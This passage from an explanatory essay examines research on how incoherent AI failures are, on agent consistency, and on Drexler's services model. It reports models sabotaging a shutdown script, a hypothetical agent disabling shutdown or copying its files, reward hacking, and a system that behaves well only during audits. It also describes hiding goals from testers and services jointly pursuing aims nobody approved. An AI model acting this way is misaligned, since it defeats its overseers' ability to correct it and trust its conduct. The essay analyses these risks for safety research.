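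Multiple-choice answers are letters, which can't be averaged, so for those questions the researchers used a version of the formula that compares probabilities. For coding tasks, they scored each software test 1 if the model's code passed and 0 if it failed.

### Longer reasoning, more scatter

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The models answered graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and general-knowledge questions (MMLU), repaired real software bugs (SWE-bench), and answered safety questions, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so some of the variation in those answers comes from the prompt rather than chance.

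Incoherence was higher on questions that a model reasoned about for longer, and in the coding tasks it rose with the number of actions. Questions that take longer are usually harder, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts was about as accurate as the shorter half, but its errors were considerably more scattered.

That comparison removes differences in difficulty between questions, but it doesn't prove that longer reasoning causes scatter. A model whose reasoning starts to go wrong may both reason for longer and reach an unusual answer. Some questions may also have wrong answers that a model can reach only through a long argument. Giving models a larger reasoning budget instead slightly reduced incoherence in all of them except Sonnet 4.

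Averaging several attempts helped more. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias stayed the same, as the theory predicts. For the model that answers 11, 13, 11, 13, averaging four independent answers at a time would keep the average at 12 but cut the variance from 1 to 0.25 and incoherence from 0.2 to about 0.06.

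Agents can rarely use this remedy once they start to act because, as Hägele and colleagues point out, some actions in the world can't be reset. An agent that deletes a database, for example, can't repeat the action and average the results. A program could still collect several proposed actions and compare them before carrying one out.

### Larger models and a measure that rises with accuracy

The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on MMLU at every level of difficulty. Incoherence fell with size on easy questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed level or rose, a trend the researchers call noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar rise on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not.

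Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found that the measure tends to rise with accuracy because of how it works. Let p_top be the share of a model's answers that match its most common answer, and p_right the share that are correct. When each answer is a single letter, then for most questions

incoherence ≈ (1 − p_top) / (1 − p_right)

If the most common answer is correct, the two shares are equal and the result is about 1, even if the model errs only once in a thousand attempts. A model that is right eight times out of nine therefore scores 1.000, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125, though both are equally consistent. Similarly, for the coding measure, if a program passes a test with probability p, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so the incoherence for that test is p, the pass rate.

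A model can become steadier over a whole set of questions while its score goes up. The models below are hypothetical, and each answers the same ten questions many times.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it always gets wrong, with the same answer | 4 | 0 |
| Questions it usually gets right | 6, each 80% of the time | 10, each 90% of the time |
| Answers that differ from its usual one | 12% | 10% |
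| Wrong answers | 52% | 10% |
| Incoherence | 0.23 | 1 |

Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the original data, including how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in all three families, and the same was true on GPQA. The data therefore show at most that, on some hard questions, fixed mistakes disappear faster than occasional ones as models get larger, not that larger models are more erratic.

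This criticism applies less to the finding about reasoning length. Accuracy fell on the questions that took longest, which should have lowered the measure, but the measure rose.

Hägele and colleagues offer two more pieces of evidence about capability. In one experiment, they trained small models, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function. Each model then took 2,048 steps of its own, starting each step where the previous one ended. As the models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably.

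RobertM objects to this reading in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, arguing that the small models missed the lowest point because they couldn't follow the path, and that nothing suggests they were aiming anywhere else. On this view, their bias measures a lack of ability, while the introduction to the "Hot Mess" paper uses bias to mean a wrong goal.

The other evidence is a 2023 survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. But the second group had to consider both whether an entity pursues a single fixed goal and whether it undermines itself. A large company has many more goals than a thermostat, which would lower its coherence rank even if its departments worked together perfectly.

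### Industrial accidents or wrong goals

Hägele and colleagues infer from these results that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal the AI wasn't trained to pursue. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down.

The inference depends on at least three assumptions: that the trends continue in models far more capable than those tested, that errors on questions with known answers resemble failures in open-ended work, and that a wrong goal in a model would show up as bias in the tests.

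The researchers make an exception for goals that training instils. They divide bias into two parts, one from missing the training objective and the other from an objective that differs from what the designers wanted. More capable models should miss the objective less, but they won't correct a bad one. For example, a support agent trained to close tickets quickly may learn to close them without solving the customers' problems, and a more capable agent would do so more reliably. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues therefore recommend relatively more research on badly chosen objectives and on reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended work).

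The critics mainly dispute the assumption that a wrong goal would show up as bias. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. The model makes very little error, and nearly all of it comes from variance, but that high share is no reason to trust the model's goals. A model that hid its goals during testing could score the same way, because it would give the answers its testers wanted apart from occasional slips.

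David Johnston defends the paper in the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He argues that if AI systems became very competent while their goals remained wrong, they would probably fail consistently, because a competent system does what serves its goal. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence against this scenario, though Johnston calls the evidence "extremely weak". Another commenter notes that varying one's actions is sometimes the best strategy, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a perfect player chooses at random.

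How much we can infer about a model's goals from scatter in its answers depends on the question. A model that wanted to please its users and one that wanted to gain their trust and later betray them would both try to answer a chemistry question correctly, so their scattered errors on GPQA would be almost no help in telling them apart. A safety question is more relevant, because the two models might want to answer it differently. In one example, chosen because its variance was among the highest, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected. That is hard to reconcile with a strong, settled preference that the model was willing to state.

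Even there, Graham and colleagues point out that a coherent model may vary its answers because the question is ambiguous or because the model is indifferent to the outcome. They cite an experiment in which models sabotaged a shutdown script so that they could finish their work, which looked like self-preservation. Later researchers found that most of the resistance disappeared once the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task.

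A fixed aim can also produce varied actions. An agent determined to avoid shutdown might copy its files in one run, argue with the operator in another and disable the shutdown script in a third. For the safety questions without answer options, Hägele and colleagues measured how much the answers varied in wording and content, so answers describing these three actions would count as scatter. Finding the common aim would require examining the purpose of each action.

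The researchers also expect incoherence on theoretical grounds. A language model is a dynamical system, which produces one state after another, and only a vanishingly small fraction of such systems optimise for a fixed goal. RobertM replies that systems able to write grammatical English are just as rare among dynamical systems, and training produces them anyway. The argument shows that pursuing a goal steadily takes deliberate training, which AI companies already provide by training agents for long tasks.

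Graham and colleagues wrote a test on which inconsistent answers are harder to explain innocently. Its 175 questions are either high-stakes or have a clearly desirable answer, such as whether someone who has had four beers may drive home. Each model answers every question 20 times, and a judge model groups the answers so that no single agent could sincerely hold two answers from different groups. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Fable 5, averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. Depending on the model, all 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of questions.

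Models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned did much worse. One, trained on a narrow set of examples of insecure code, averaged about 2.4 positions. When asked 20 times to describe itself, it gave five incompatible identities. Safety researchers use such models as stand-ins for misaligned AI, but a model that describes itself so inconsistently is a poor stand-in for one that steadily pursues a bad goal. The ordinary models' low scores are also weaker evidence than they seem, because companies train their models to give most of the answers the researchers considered clearly desirable.

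### The same task, five or ten times

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether an agent behaves consistently. Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks many times, and each succeeds in half of its attempts. One always completes the same five tasks and fails the others, so its owner can learn which tasks to give it. The other completes each task half the time, so its owner can't predict whether a particular attempt will succeed.

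Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference with a score for each task. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts, its consistency on that task is

C = (2p − 1)²

The agent that always completes the same five tasks scores 1 on all ten, and the unpredictable one scores 0. An agent that completes a task in four of five attempts scores only 0.36 on it. One that fails all five attempts scores 1, because the score measures only how consistent the results are.

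The team ran each task five times on each of 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. In 165 of the tasks, agents had to browse the web and handle files. In another 26, they had to change bookings and pay refunds for an airline's customers. Consistency was low for all the models and had improved little over two years, while accuracy had risen much more. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. The researchers had turned off the deliberate randomness in how a model picks its words, in the models where this was possible, so ordinary use might well produce more variation.

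Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more consistent, possibly because larger models can approach a task in more ways. This is compatible with the finding that larger models answer multiple-choice questions more consistently. A multiple-choice question has only a few possible answers, whereas an agent can complete a refund by many routes and make a mistake on any of them.

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) looked at which differences between runs matter. Six models each did 19 tasks ten times, for a total of 1,140 runs. All six were older than the best models in the Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues. The tasks used simulated tools, such as a calendar and an email account, that always returned the same result for the same request. The agents used tools in a fairly similar order from run to run (0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the inputs they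 gave those tools were less similar (0.69).

Agents completed 90.2% of runs correctly when they used much the same sequence of tools from run to run, compared with 61.2% when the sequence varied more. Differences in the details of the tool calls had no clear relation to success, perhaps because searching for "Alice" and "alice" finds the same person. The link between a steady sequence and success may partly reflect task difficulty, since easy tasks encourage both.

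Vague requests produced more variation than clear ones. An agent asked to "help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow" has several reasonable places to begin, and 60% of the differences between runs started in the first two steps. The user can make the agent more consistent in these cases by stating what they want.

Neither study treats consistency as proof that an agent behaves well. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and honest about its confidence while pursuing goals its user doesn't share.

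### Services with limited roles

If neither consistent nor scattered behaviour reveals an AI's aims, another approach is to design systems that don't need long-term aims of their own. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objects to picturing advanced AI as a single rational mind with a goal, an idea borrowed from idealised models of human decision makers. He proposes a growing collection of services instead. *AI Services (CAIS)*, a reference page on the proposal, defines a service as a system that delivers limited results on some task, using limited resources and time. Translating a contract by five o'clock for $20 is a service, but making a company grow is not, because that work is never finished.

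One can set out the argument as four premises:

1. Even very hard work, including research that improves AI, consists of tasks with limited results, resources and time.
2. A system that does such tasks needs no aims that reach beyond them.
3. People can combine the tasks into large projects while keeping the decisions about what to pursue.
4. Combining them does not create a new agent with long-term aims of its own.

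If all four are true, AI services can be very powerful without forming a single agent with goals of its own. The argument requires only that people can get the benefits without building such an agent, not that building one is impossible.

Drexler's later proposal, *The Open Agency Model*, describes how people might combine the services. For work such as building a factory or developing a drug, it treats planning, choosing between plans, carrying them out, reporting and auditing as separate roles, with people guiding the whole process. Drexler argues that merging these roles into one opaque process would have drawbacks without making the work simpler. The proposal separates roles, not necessarily AI systems, so one very capable model could fill several roles.

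The first premise is easier to believe now that agents have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a precisely stated question, in a few days. The second premise is weaker, because limiting a task doesn't limit the means an agent will use to complete it. For example, each of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had only one test problem to solve.

### Competition, and parts that act as one

Richard Ngo discussed the services model with Drexler several times. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he called the model's ideas important but doubted many of its conclusions. Sceptics of the model have two main replies.

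One reply is that unified agents will outcompete services even if services are safer. This argument depends on three premises: an agent that keeps track of the whole job does better work than services that hand parts of it to each other, companies will adopt whatever works better, and an agent that works well over long periods will have long-term aims of its own.

The evidence that a single agent does better work than a team is mixed, since single agents did better at crafting tasks but worse at financial research. Where a single agent does better, companies have a reason to use one, but they also pay for its accidents and may accept slower work to have fewer of them.

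The most doubtful step in the argument is the inference that an agent doing long tasks will develop long-term aims. An accountant needs a year's records to close a company's books but doesn't need any ambition to run the company. Similarly, shared context gives an agent more information but doesn't by itself give it a purpose of its own. However, a long task gives an agent more reasons to avoid interruption and gather resources, and training that rewards only the final result may strengthen both tendencies. The experiments in which a single agent beat a team measured the quality of its work, so they can't show whether its aims changed.

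The other reply is that services may come to act as one agent even though nobody designed them to. Its premises are that services pass information to each other and to their successors, that together they can steadily push towards a result no single service was told to pursue, and that nobody can notice and stop this.

Suppose a shop uses three services, none of which has a task lasting more than a day. One sets prices, another buys advertising, and the third reads the day's sales and writes instructions for the next day's services. Each day's instructions keep whatever raised sales the day before. After a year, the shop may be charging more to customers who rarely compare prices and exaggerating in its adverts, because both raised sales. Together, the services would have pursued higher sales all year, as persistently as a single agent would have.

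In this example the fourth premise fails because the third does. Nobody chose what the shop should pursue, so the daily instructions determined it. If the owner had been required to approve each policy change, the services could still have been fast and capable, but the owner could have rejected any new way of raising sales. That works only if the owner understands the changes and has time to consider them, which is harder with hundreds of services than with three.

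The reply also limits what tests of a single model can show. One commenter on RobertM's essay argues that the ability to plan and pursue a goal over a long time might come from the program around a model rather than the model itself. Even if the shop's services all ran on a model whose answers varied between attempts, the shop would still use its sales record to keep the successful changes and discard the others, much as averaging removes such variation. The tests of AI organisations also showed that groups of agents can behave worse than the same model does alone.

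### Predictable systems with bad aims

Both replies are about whether AI systems will become unified, and neither settles whether unified systems would have bad aims. A collection of services can have bad aims too. An insurer's claims service, for example, might reject every valid claim above $5,000 because its designers rewarded it for saving money. It would harm those customers even though it has a limited role, finishes each task in seconds and behaves the same way every time.

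Predictability makes this harm easier to find. An auditor who checks ten valid claims above $5,000 will see ten wrongful rejections. If the service rejected 1% of such claims at random, the same check would find no wrongful rejections about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). Random rejections would harm far fewer people, but they could continue for much longer.

This benefit depends on the service treating audited claims like any others. A system that recognised audits and behaved well during them would be consistent in every test and would go on rejecting claims afterwards. Repeating the test wouldn't help, because it would measure only how reliably the system behaves during audits. The insurer would have to compare the service's decisions in ordinary use with what customers were owed.

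If auditing were separated from the work, as Drexler proposes, an auditor would have that job. But if the same model handles and audits the claims, and in both roles it learned from the same rewards to count a rejected claim as money saved, the auditor may approve every rejection. The insurer would then be most likely to notice through someone outside the arrangement, such as a regulator or a customer who complains.
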